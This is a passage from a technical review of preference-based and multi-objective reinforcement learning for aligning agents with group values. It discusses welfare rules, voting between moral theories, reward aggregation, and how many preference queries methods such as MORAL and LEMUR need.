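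As in Mu and colleagues' method, the policies are a single network that takes weights as an input, here the weights of a cluster. The repeated queries keep the rewards up to date as the agent's behaviour changes, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say the queries also encourage people to reflect on their values.

### Results with simulated societies

The respondents in both test environments were programs. In Firefighters, an agent rescues people from a burning building and puts out the fire. The values are professionalism and proximity, where proximity means saving lives at all costs. The society had 15 respondents, three for each of five sets of weights. The second environment comes from *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026). In it, a car drives to a destination while respecting pedestrians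 and avoiding bumps, and the values are achievement, safety and comfort. This society had 28 respondents, two for each of 14 sets of weights.

The table compares the method with two others over ten runs. "Clustering only" learns from the fixed answers, with no further queries during training. Mu and colleagues' method doesn't form clusters, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave it evenly spaced weights and assigned each respondent to the best match. The last column gives the maximum utility loss, which is the largest shortfall against a set of reference policies trained on the true rewards.

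| Environment | Method | Representativeness | Average coherence | Conciseness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Clustering only | 0.915 | 0.859 | 0.163 | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | Mu and colleagues | 0.922 | 0.892 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Car | Clustering only | 0.771 | 0.695 | 0.051 | 18.6 |
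| Car | Mu and colleagues | 0.890 | 0.761 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
| Car | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 0.908 | 0.839 | 0.044 | 1.52 |

The clearest result is that clustering without further queries failed. In Firefighters, it predicted 91.5% of the respondents' preferences on unseen pairs, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. A reward model can predict most preferences between trajectories in a fixed set and still assign the wrong rewards to behaviour that a policy finds during training.

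The gain over Mu and colleagues' method is smaller. The advantage in coherence comes partly from the new method receiving separate answers about each value and training directly on them. In the car environment, the difference in utility loss is within the variation between runs. Still, the new method usefully compressed 14 sets of weights into four to six clusters while predicting about 91% of preferences. Some clusters had different weights but led to the same policy, much as the delivery robot behaves identically at task weights of 0.51 and 0.9. In Firefighters, only 47% of the clusters' policies were exactly on the reference Pareto front.

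The amount of feedback is the main obstacle to using the method with people. Before training, each respondent answered 100 queries about each value and 100 about overall preference. During training in Firefighters, 11 respondents judged 300 pairs every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That makes 1.3 million judgements, or 88,000 pairs per respondent. At ten seconds a pair, each person would need about six working weeks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their feedback as less intensive than Mu and colleagues', but acknowledge that real applications would need fewer queries. Their questions are easier, but only slightly fewer, since Mu and colleagues' method used about 1.5 million judgements.

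### When people disagree about what a value means

All the simulated respondents used the same true reward for each value, so the tests didn't include disagreement about what a value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that near-consensus exists in many settings, such as medicine. This seems plausible for comfort in a car but less so for helping. Suppose 70 of 100 residents think helping means stopping for everyone who is sitting on the ground, and the other 30 think it means leaving people alone unless they ask. When the two definitions rank a pair differently, a shared ranking can agree with at most 70% of the residents, which it does by following the majority.

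The 30 residents may care most about helping, but overall they prefer shifts in which the robot bothers fewer people. The algorithm would therefore tend to put them in a cluster with a low weight on "helping", alongside people who don't care about it. The council's readable account of its residents would then be wrong, and the minority's policy would include little help of any kind.

Low coherence can be a sign of this false consensus, but it can also come from poor learning. In the car environment, for example, the coherence of comfort was only 0.75, although every respondent meant the same thing by it. Learning separate rewards for each person would avoid the false consensus, but people's weights could then no longer be compared on a common scale. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave personal meanings to future work.

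### A rule that favours the worse-off

Separate policies don't help when everyone shares one robot. Before training starts, the people affected could instead agree on a rule for combining their interests. They can debate the rule without knowing which shifts the robot will later produce. Once the rule is fixed, no single respondent can use the queries to push another group's weight towards zero.

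A common choice is the generalised Gini welfare function, which the economist John Weymark described in 1981. It sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

$$\phi_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{u})=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,u_i^{\uparrow},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_K>0$$

Here $u_1^{\uparrow}$ is the utility of the worst-off person, whoever that is, and $u_K^{\uparrow}$ is that of the best-off. Suppose there are two people, with a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off and 1/3 on the better-off. If both have a utility of 4, welfare is 4. If one has 9 and the other has 1, welfare is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times9\approx3.67$. The rule ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1), although (9, 1) has the higher average utility, 5 compared with 4.

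*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) justifies the rule by three properties. Efficiency means that the chosen solution is Pareto-optimal. Impartiality means that swapping two people's utilities doesn't change welfare. Equity means that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises welfare, as long as their order stays the same. In the example, moving one unit turns (9, 1) into (8, 2) and raises welfare from 3.67 to 4.

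Someone still has to choose the weights. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility counts only the worst-off person. (4, 4) scores higher than (9, 1) only when the worse-off person's weight exceeds 0.625, so someone who wants (9, 1) could get it by arguing for a weight of 0.6.

Other rules compare the options differently. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) favours Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, which is 16 for (4, 4) and 9 for (9, 1). Michailidis's *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* identifies equitable policies using Lorenz dominance, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. This rule adds up utilities from the worst-off person upwards and ranks one outcome above another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The totals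 are 4 and 8 for (4, 4), and 1 and 10 for (9, 1), so neither dominates. But (8, 2), with totals of 2 and 10, dominates (9, 1).

All these rules need utilities that are comparable between people, which is a serious difficulty for learned rewards. Suppose the second person's learned utility is 10 points too high in every outcome. That person's preferences are unchanged, but the two outcomes become (4, 14) and (9, 11). The second outcome now has higher Gini welfare (9.67 against 7.33) and higher Nash welfare (99 against 56). A weighted sum would still rank the outcomes as before, because the constant adds the same amount to both. Rescaling one person's utilities by a factor of ten can also reverse the Gini ranking, but not the Nash ranking.

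### Learning rewards under a fairness rule

In *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023) build the Gini rule into both reward learning and policy training. Each objective represents the interests of one user or group, and a neural network estimates a reward for each objective. The Bradley-Terry model then uses the Gini welfare of two trajectories, rather than a weighted sum with fixed weights, to predict which one is preferred. The agent trains to maximise the Gini welfare of its average returns. At every update, the objective with the lowest return gets the largest weight, so two objectives swap weights when one's return overtakes the other's.

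This partly solves the comparability problem, because the answers now depend on who is worse off and so contain information about utility levels. But it assumes that respondents judge trajectories by the Gini rule, with the same weights. If a respondent cares less about equality than the rule assumes, the network will adjust its estimate of people's utilities to fit the answers.

Siddique and colleagues tested the method in three simulations with synthetic preferences. The first was a conservation problem in which sea otters eat endangered abalones, so protecting one species can wipe out the other. In the second, an agent collected gold, gems and stones on a 5-by-5 grid. The third was a traffic light at a junction with four approaches, each treated as a separate objective. They compared the fair method with ordinary preference-based learning and PPO, and in all three simulations it had the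 highest Gini welfare, the most even returns and the best result for the worst-off objective.

The welfare result is unsurprising, since only the fair method was designed to maximise that measure. The traffic test is more informative because it shows a drawback. Total waiting time was slightly higher because the controller gave more priority to approaches with fewer cars. If 30 cars wait on one road and three on another, treating the roads equally gives each driver on the quieter road more influence. The 2020 paper's case for impartiality assumes that all objectives deserve equal treatment, and somebody has to decide what those objectives are. Treating residents equally might make sense for the delivery robot, but there is no obvious reason to treat packages and dirty tiles equally.

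Judging short trajectories by the Gini rule can also penalise taking turns. Suppose the robot serves one neighbourhood on odd days and another on even days, giving utilities of (8, 0) and (0, 8). Each day has a welfare of 2.67, so a respondent would prefer a day with (3, 3), which has a welfare of 3. But the alternating schedule gives each neighbourhood an average of 4, so both are better off than with (3, 3) every day. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for this reason that fairness requires maximising the welfare of average returns instead of the average welfare of single episodes. The agent in the 2023 method does maximise the welfare of average returns, but its reward network is trained on judgements of single segments. A traffic light has to favour one road at a time, so almost any short segment will look unfair.

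Later work relaxes some of these conditions. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) added synthetic respondents who were short-sighted, inconsistent or subject to random errors, and report that the policies remained both efficient and balanced. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) point out that a single policy trained under a fixed welfare rule is not enough when users' preferences change or are unknown, so they look for a set of fair policies. This again leaves open who chooses from the set.

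### Votes between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider rewards that may have no common scale. Their agent is unsure which moral theory is right, for example one that maximises well-being or one that forbids certain acts. Each theory has its own reward and a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct. The designer sets the credences or takes them from a survey of the people affected. Summing the rewards weighted by credence would favour any theory whose rewards are larger numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory to have a "proportional say", meaning influence that depends on its credence and not on its units.

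Their first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for an episode and scales the votes by credence. Each theory's votes are cast strategically, through learning, which creates two problems. A theory with little at stake can still use its full budget, so it can have as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. Good compromises can also lose. Suppose one theory rates stopping at 10, calling for help at 9 and driving on at 0, while another rates them at 0, 9 and 10. Calling for help is the obvious compromise, but it can lose because each theory's votes go to its favourite.

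Variance voting removes the strategy and uses the theories' actual preferences. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward that theory $i$ expects after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu_i(s)$ be its average over the available actions. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared distance of $Q_i$ from $\mu_i$, taken over all the actions and over the states that the agent meets. For each action, theory $i$ casts the vote

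$$V_i=\frac{Q_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The agent multiplies each vote by the theory's credence $C_i$, adds up the results and takes the action with the largest total.

The same calculation works for norm rewards, with the share of residents who support each norm in place of the credence. Suppose the robot always has two options, stopping and cleaning. The helping reward is 80 for stopping and 0 for cleaning, while the cleaning reward is 0 for stopping and 4 for cleaning. After normalisation, the options differ by 2 on each reward. The robot then stops if 60% of residents support helping and 40% support cleaning, and cleans if the shares are reversed. Without normalisation, it would stop in both cases.

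This improves on MORAL's normalisation, which divides by a total return and so is sensitive to added constants. Here the constants cancel, because only differences between options count. The variance is averaged over all states, so a norm that matters in just one state out of a hundred has a low variance and therefore a strong influence when that state occurs. Once the variances settle, the method amounts to training on a weighted sum with weights of $C_i/\sigma_i$. It therefore sets the weights without the preference queries that MORAL puts to a respondent.

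But the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the robot has a third action, driving into the person, worth −400 on the helping reward and 0 on the cleaning reward. The spread of the helping reward grows from 40 to about 210, so the gap between stopping and cleaning, divided by that spread, shrinks from 2 to 0.38. The robot now cleans, even with 60% support for helping. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that voting rules without a dictator can't avoid all defects of this kind. Ecoffet and Lehman found that Nash voting was more resistant to irrelevant options, but its training often failed to reach a stable outcome.

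### Pooled answers are also a vote

A designer who doesn't choose a voting rule may still use one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks the options by Borda count. Borda count scores an option by adding up, over all the alternatives, the share of respondents who prefer it to that alternative.

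The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each option $i$ has its own reward $u_i$ and respondents compare every pair equally often. The best fit then satisfies

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}=\sum_{j\ne i}p(i\succ j)$$

where $p(i\succ j)$ is the share of respondents who prefer $i$ to $j$. The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side is larger for options with larger rewards, so the two orders must match.

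Suppose 55% of residents rank the robot's policies in the order courier, all-rounder, helper, and the other 45% rank them all-rounder, helper, courier. The courier wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others, for a score of 1.10. The all-rounder wins 45% against the courier and 100% against the helper, for a score of 1.45. The pooled reward model therefore puts the all-rounder first, although a majority prefers the courier to every alternative. If nobody sees the helper policy, the courier wins by 0.55 to 0.45, so the choice of which trajectories to show can decide the outcome.

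Borda count is a reasonable rule, and choosing a policy that nobody ranks last may be better than following a narrow majority. But few designers who pool answers know they are using Borda count. Pooling also matches it exactly only when the model can give every option its own reward. MORAL fits only a few weights to chosen pairs, so pooling several people's answers there would produce a different and less predictable compromise.

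### Norms that take strict priority

Every method so far allows a large enough gain on one objective to compensate for a loss on another. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, argue that an agent must follow some norms completely. A robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however much time that would save. They also think observing people can't establish such norms, because it teaches an agent what people habitually do, which may not be ethical. MORAL's agents broke vases when deliveries had more weight, which supports part of this concern.

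Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write each moral value as a list of norms and a score for how praiseworthy each action is. An agent loses one point whenever it does something forbidden or fails to do something required, and gains points for praiseworthy actions. An ethical policy never breaks a norm and earns as many points for praiseworthy actions as possible. The agent looks for the ethical policy that does best at its task.

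A weighted sum can still give ethics strict priority over the task. Their algorithm adds the ethical reward to the task reward with a weight large enough that only ethical policies are optimal. In their example, an agent walking to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, throw it at another agent, which is forbidden, or take it to a bin, which earns an ethical point. It loses one task point per step. If using the bin adds three steps to the journey, any ethical weight above 3 makes the agent use it. The designer calculates the weight from the priority, so no respondent can lower it.

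The approach is persuasive for prohibitions but demanding for good deeds. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recognise that some actions are good without being obligatory, yet their definition requires the agent to do as much good as it can before considering its task. If helping a passer-by is praiseworthy, the delivery robot has to follow the helper policy, which helps eight people and delivers four packages. The all-rounder policy, which helps five people and delivers six packages, would count as unethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may seem too restrictive but defend it as necessary for their guarantees.

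The main reply is that someone has to write the norms down. Preference-based methods exist because many norms are hard to state. A rule against throwing rubbish at someone, for example, is easier to write for a small grid world than for a robot on a pavement. The method also assumes that the norms don't contradict each other and that at least one policy obeys all of them. Groups that disagree may supply norms that violate both assumptions.

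Giving a learned norm reward the same priority would require a fixed boundary between compliance and violation. The reward doesn't provide one, because AIRL and comparisons only rank trajectories, and adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the ranking. The boundary has to come from somewhere else, so it is more practical to write a few prohibitions by hand and learn trade-offs only among the policies that comply with them.

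## How many comparisons are needed, and whether choosing them helps

Preference queries take up people's time, and the methods described so far need very different numbers of them. MORAL set its weights with 25 answers, while the simulated firefighting society of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave 1.3 million judgements. Much of the difference is because MORAL learns only two or three weights, while most of the other methods learn whole reward functions.

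### A lower limit from counting

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the number of candidates. For three rewards, MORAL's prior covers one eighth of a ball of radius 1, and this region has a volume of about 0.524. Dividing it into cubes with sides of 0.1 gives about 524 cubes, and knowing the right cube fixes every weight to within 0.05. Since $\log_2 524\approx9.03$, finding that cube takes about nine perfect answers. That is one more than for weights that sum to one, because MORAL's prior also lets the length of the weight vector vary.

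Mistakes raise the limit. Suppose one answer in ten is random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so 5% of all answers are wrong. The information in each answer is then at most

$$1+0.05\log_2 0.05+0.95\log_2 0.95\approx0.714\ \text{bits}$$

and the limit rises to $9.03/0.714\approx12.7$, so between twelve and thirteen answers.

People usually care about the robot's behaviour, which can stay the same over a wide range of weights. If its designers had already trained the courier, helper and all-rounder policies, two error-free comparisons would be enough to find a resident's favourite.

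A reward network has far more unknowns. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone have $64\times64=4{,}096$ adjustable numbers, so learning one bit about each would take 4,096 answers.

This way of counting overstates how many comparisons are needed, because many settings of a network rank behaviour almost identically. Zhou and Biyik learned useful rewards from 68 answers per task, including eight used to initialise the network. Their method restricts learning to 200 directions in parameter space. Since 68 bits are too few to determine even those 200 directions, the answers can't have determined the whole network. The answers only had to change the network enough for it to predict most preferences between the kinds of trajectories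 in the test.

### Near ties make answers less informative

The counting argument assumes that each answer can rule out half of the candidates, which becomes harder as learning proceeds. Once only similar weight vectors remain, the useful queries are pairs of shifts that those vectors rank differently. A respondent whose own weights lie among them will find the two shifts almost equally good, so under the Bradley-Terry model the answer is nearly random.

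Suppose two candidate weight vectors are a Euclidean distance of 0.05 apart, and two shifts differ by at most 1 on each of three normalised rewards. The candidates' predictions of the score gap between the shifts can then differ by at most $0.05\times\sqrt3\approx0.087$. In the best query for telling the candidates apart, the two predicted gaps are 0.043 and −0.043, which give probabilities of 0.511 and 0.489 of picking the same shift. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct candidate would take about 3,200 such answers.

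If every gap were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 0.607 and 0.393, and about 32 answers would be enough. The number of queries needed therefore depends heavily on how reliably people can tell similar shifts apart. Normalising the rewards changes how reliable the algorithm assumes people are, but not how reliable they actually are. The scripted respondents in MORAL's main experiments never made mistakes, so people may need to answer many more queries.

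Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, give a general result of this kind. For $d$ objectives, an error of $\epsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of failure, they state that a sufficient number of comparisons is

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $O$ means that they leave out a constant factor. They also state that no algorithm can do better than the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. Under this result, halving the error takes four times as many answers. With perfect answers, it would take only one more bit per weight. Choosing queries cleverly can reduce the constant factor but can't remove the $1/\epsilon^2$.

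Their paper presents the task as inferring a hidden reward vector, but the proof assumes the trajectories' returns are known and uses logistic regression to fit weights to the differences between them. The result therefore applies to MORAL's query stage and not to learning the norm rewards. The result also requires the differences to cover every direction, but doesn't specify how well. This condition can hold even if only one pair of shifts in a thousand differs in cleaning, but learning the weight on cleaning will then take far longer than the formula implies.

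*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the environment and its reward vector are both known. Its algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for a user with a number of queries that is quasilinear in the number of objectives (proportional to it, apart from logarithmic factors). Ten objectives would need somewhat more than twice as many queries as five. A search over a grid of weights scales much worse, because it grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

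In one version, the user compares two whole policies. Policies are hard to show, so in the other version the user compares two small sets of weighted, representative trajectories. A resident might see that one robot works a courier-like shift three days out of five and a helper-like shift the other two. MORAL shows one trajectory from each side, so its respondent could mistake a lucky shift for a typical one.

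Better question formats can also reduce the effort. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) notes that people find it easier to compare options than to score them, and that their comparisons are usually more consistent over time. It also found that ranking or clustering several options at once worked better than pairwise comparisons, and that users liked ranking best. Five shifts have 120 possible orders, so one ranking can convey up to 6.9 bits. Seven separate comparisons could convey about as much but might require watching 14 shifts.

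### What the measured counts bought

The table shows how many answers each experiment used, what result it got and what else the method needed. Programs gave the answers in every row except the one marked as a human trial.

| Experiment | Answers per respondent | Result | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL, Emergency | 10 | Everyone saved, but less time on the extinguisher | 50 demonstrations, a task reward, 6 or 9 million simulator steps |
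| MORAL, Emergency | 25 | Close match to the respondent's priorities | The same |
| MORAL, Delivery | 25 | Close match to most target ratios | 2,000 demonstrations, a task reward, 20 million steps |
| LEMUR, MO-Cheetah | 260 | Adequate policies for both respondents | 850,000 steps |
| LEMUR, MO-Cheetah | 3,900 (the default) | Returns close to the oracle's | The same |
| LEMUR, MO-Cheetah | 5,200 | Faster learning than with small budgets | The same |
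| LEMUR, human trial | 200 | Visibly different gaits and a balanced compromise | 480,000 steps after exploration |
| Zhou and Biyik, 12 control tasks | 68 | Policies as good as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the true reward | Stored trajectories, 1 million policy updates |

MORAL's 25 answers in Emergency are within a small multiple of the theoretical lower limit. With only two rewards, the same counting argument gives 79 regions and a lower limit of about seven answers. Peschl and colleagues found that ten answers were enough for the agent to save everyone consistently over three training runs. The other 15 mostly improved how the agent used its remaining time.

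Much of what MORAL learns comes from the demonstrations. In Emergency, 50 recordings of 75 steps contain 3,750 actions, each chosen from nine options. The recordings could therefore convey up to about 12,000 bits, compared with 25 from the answers to the queries. Most of those bits are predictable or irrelevant to the norm, but counting only the queries still understates how much input MORAL needs. In Delivery, the two demonstrators' recordings contain 100,000 actions. Programs produced these with almost no effort, but a person choosing one action per second would need almost 28 hours.

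A grid world simulator can run millions of steps quickly, but collecting that many steps can be impractical elsewhere. At one step per second, a physical robot would need 69 days for 6 million steps and 231 days for 20 million. MORAL also spreads its queries evenly over training, so the respondent has to be available throughout. Answering 25 queries may take only a few minutes in total, but in Delivery the queries come hundreds of thousands of steps apart.

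*LEMUR* tests how few answers a method needs to learn whole rewards. Each of the two respondents on MO-Cheetah gave between 260 and 5,200 answers. Returns improved with more answers, but 260 were enough for adequate policies on both utilities. The respondents also judged under stated weights, which gives the reward models information that most people could not provide.

The human trial gives a better estimate of the effort involved. Two of the paper's authors answered the queries, one preferring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. They watched pairs of 50-step clips side by side and either picked one, marked them as equal or skipped the pair. Each person gave 200 answers over eight sessions, which took less than 30 minutes in total, or under nine seconds per query. At that speed, the default budget of 3,900 queries would take almost ten hours per person.

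After training on one respondent's answers alone, the robot took long, bounding strides. The other respondent's answers led to a low, crouched gait, and LEMUR found a policy between the two. Adikari and colleagues judged these results from the robot's movements and did not measure how satisfied the respondents were. They also point out that the respondents knew the task and the method. The trial shows that a few hundred human answers can shape a robot's gait, but not that residents with conflicting views could agree on a policy after half an hour.

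LEMUR also coped reasonably well when a program flipped up to 15% of the answers. Flipping 15% is equivalent to making 30% random, because a random answer is right half the time. Mu and colleagues' method deteriorated more under the same noise. With thousands of answers, a model can average out independent mistakes, but not mistakes that many people share, such as preferring whichever gait looks more energetic on video.

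### Reusing rewards for new people

A system with many users doesn't have to learn each person's reward from scratch. Reward factorisation learns a few base rewards from many users' comparisons and represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of these. A new user's answers then only have to determine the weights. MORAL also learns base rewards first and then their weights, but it learns the base rewards from labelled demonstrations instead of other people's answers.

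Researchers have developed this idea mainly for language models. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a separate reward function for each user to score how well a response suits a prompt, and models that user's choices between pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's comparisons into a reference set, which it uses to infer that person's preferences, and a separate target set for the personalised reward. It also tracks how uncertain the inferred preferences are, which is useful because a few answers usually fit several sets of weights. The personalised reward can guide further training, or the system can generate several responses and return the highest-scoring one. The second option avoids training a new model for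 every user. A robot cannot try out several whole shifts and keep the best one, but it could use a policy that takes weights as an input.

There are 10,626 ways to divide the weight between five base rewards in steps of 0.05, so by the counting argument, a new user must answer at least 14 queries, even if every answer is error-free. For 1,000 users, that makes at least 14,000 answers, compared with 3.9 million if each user gave LEMUR's default number. This potential saving depends on the base rewards covering what new users care about. If nobody in the original group cared about dirty tiles, no choice of weights will make the robot clean them for someone who does.

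### Scoring a query

Active selection can reduce the number of comparisons needed only if its scoring rule gives high scores to informative queries. With the Bradley-Terry model, MORAL's volume-removal rule gives its top score of 0.5 to a pair of identical trajectories. Every weight vector gives each trajectory a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the formula counts half of the probability over weight vectors as removed whichever one the respondent picks. But the answer provides no information about the weights, because it is equally likely under every weight vector.

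The simpler formula that MORAL uses to sample weights avoids this. Its value for two identical trajectories is $\min(1,e^0)=1$, so neither answer removes anything and the query scores zero. A query also scores zero when all candidates agree on which shift is better.

Peschl and colleagues write their selection rule with the Bradley-Terry probability and introduce the simpler formula only for sampling, so it is unclear from their description which one scored the queries. They report that active selection picks pairs with larger differences between competing goals. This fits the simpler formula better, because under the Bradley-Terry version a pair with no difference can get the top score.

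*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed information gain as an alternative. Zhou and Biyik use the same rule for reward networks. For a query $Q$ with answer $y$, it is

$$I(y;\mathbf{w}\mid Q)=H(y\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[H(y\mid\mathbf{w},Q)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the algorithm is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would remain if the algorithm knew the respondent's weights. The rule therefore favours queries that the algorithm finds hard to predict but the respondent finds easy to answer. In practice, the algorithm estimates both terms by averaging over weights sampled from its current distribution.

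The table shows the three rules applied to the robot, again assuming that only the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) remain and are equally likely.

| Query | Volume removal, Bradley-Terry | Volume removal, simpler formula | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical courier shifts | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| All-rounder or dawdler | 0.32 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| All-rounder or courier | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
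| Five all-rounder shifts or five courier shifts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The Bradley-Terry version cannot distinguish the useless first query from the two useful ones at the bottom, but information gain ranks all four sensibly. By this measure, longer trajectories are also more useful. Five shifts make the gap in total reward five times as large, so the respondent is much less likely to pick the wrong side, and the answer conveys about eight times as much information.

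Some active methods use only the first term of information gain, the entropy of the predicted answer. These methods have the same flaw as Bradley-Terry volume removal, because the answer is least predictable when the two trajectories are identical. Another common rule, disagreement, picks the pair on which several reward models differ most. Zhou and Biyik found that information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

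### Where active selection has helped

The clearest support for active selection comes from MORAL in the Delivery world. Peschl and colleagues compared active queries with random ones, using the same 27 target ratios as their main experiment. With active queries, the trained policies came closer to their targets as the number of answers increased. More answers helped less when the queries were random, and 50 random queries gave worse results than 25.

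The difference is plausible because MORAL has few unknowns. Suppose there are only two rewards and the task weight is between 0 and 1. Each pair of shifts has a tipping point, the weight at which the respondent would be indifferent between them. A perfect answer shows which side of this point the weight is on. If the algorithm can always ask about the middle of the remaining range, four answers narrow it to less than 0.1. If the tipping points are random, the same precision takes about 19 answers, because most of the later ones fall outside the range still in doubt. Narrowing the range to 0.01 takes seven answers with midpoint queries and about 200 with random ones.

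Choosing queries probably helps MORAL more because its pairs come from a single policy. Random pairs from one policy often show nearly the same trade-off twice, and Peschl and colleagues suspect that this is why random queries did poorly. With their settings and 25 queries, MORAL draws roughly 530 pairs between queries and keeps the one with the highest score, so even a crude score can be enough to avoid the many uninformative pairs.

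Random selection did worse with 50 queries than with 25, which uninformative pairs alone would not explain. Part of the reason may be that the scripted respondent judges only proportions, and so sometimes prefers a shift in which the robot did less of everything. No non-negative weights can explain such an answer, and fitting it distorts the weights. Random selection can include these pairs, but volume removal with the simpler formula scores them zero, because doing more is better under every weight vector. If this is the cause, part of the benefit of active selection comes from avoiding answers that MORAL cannot represent.

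Peschl and colleagues also replaced some of the answers to 50 active queries with random answers. The deviation rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random and more slowly beyond that. With 30% random answers, active queries still gave slightly better results than randomly chosen queries with no random answers. They conclude that active selection did not make MORAL more likely to settle on poor weights.

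The sharp rise at 10% is still a concern. About five of the 50 answers would be random, and only two or three of these would be wrong. The answers could still convey up to 36 bits, four times what the weights require, so a lack of information cannot explain the loss. The cause may be an early mistake that changes the policy, which then determines the pairs that MORAL can ask about. Random noise is also only a rough substitute for human mistakes, because people make more mistakes when two options are close and may change their minds about moral choices.

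LEMUR gained much less from active selection. Adikari and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs that an entropy-based rule chose from ten times as many candidates. Active selection was consistently better on MO-Cheetah, but only slightly. The length of the clips being compared mattered more. With 300 answers per respondent, the agent learned from clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps. It progressed faster at first with the shorter clips, but its returns levelled off after about 200,000 training steps, while returns with 50-step clips kept improving.

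Adikari and colleagues conclude that how much behaviour a query covers matters more than which pair it shows. Their test fixed the number of queries but not the time people spend on them. A 50-step clip contains 50 times as much behaviour as a single step and takes longer to watch. The extra viewing time may be worthwhile, since a single step of a running robot is very hard to judge, but the test doesn't show which length makes the best use of people's time. It also used an entropy-based rule to choose queries, and choosing them by information gain might have given a larger improvement.

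Zhou and Biyik tested information gain more thoroughly. They used five ways of representing uncertainty about a reward network on 12 simulated control tasks and chose 60 queries per task from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Roughly 5–15% of the synthetic answers were mistakes. The table shows how much active selection changed average prediction quality during learning, measured as the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve.

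| Way of representing uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's 200-direction method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods. It made little difference to Zhou and Biyik's method, which already learned quickly from random pairs. Although the actively learned rewards differed in how well they predicted preferences on test pairs, the policies trained on them performed about equally well, so better predictions don't guarantee better behaviour.

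The advantage disappeared when Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with crowd-sourced human labels that Yuan and colleagues had published in 2023. No active method beat its random counterpart, and none of the methods predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a single reward could not represent. This would hurt active selection in particular, because the algorithm would still rate a pair that divides people as uncertain, however many answers it collected. The result is weak evidence against active selection for one consistent respondent, but it is a reason for caution about letting a group of residents answer MORAL's queries.

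The size of the pool also helps explain the different results. In a pool of 150,000 varied pairs, a random pair is likely to show a real difference in behaviour, and a network with thousands of parameters can learn something from almost any answer. LEMUR's random pairs are informative too, because its pool comes from an agent that explores widely. MORAL has few weights to learn and a pool of similar trajectories, so careful selection helps more.

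A broader pool might therefore help MORAL more than a better scoring rule. AIRL already produces an imitation policy for each demonstrator, so the designers could add shifts generated by these policies with little extra work. The first query could then compare a shift spent mostly on helping with one spent mostly on cleaning, before the agent had learned to do either. The learned rewards should also be fairly reliable on these shifts, because the shifts resemble the behaviour AIRL used to train the rewards.

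## Whether people's judgments fit a weighted sum

More queries can determine a respondent's weights only if the respondent judges trajectories by something like a weighted sum. Some reasonable preferences don't have this form, and people don't always give the same answer twice.

### A balanced policy that no weights select

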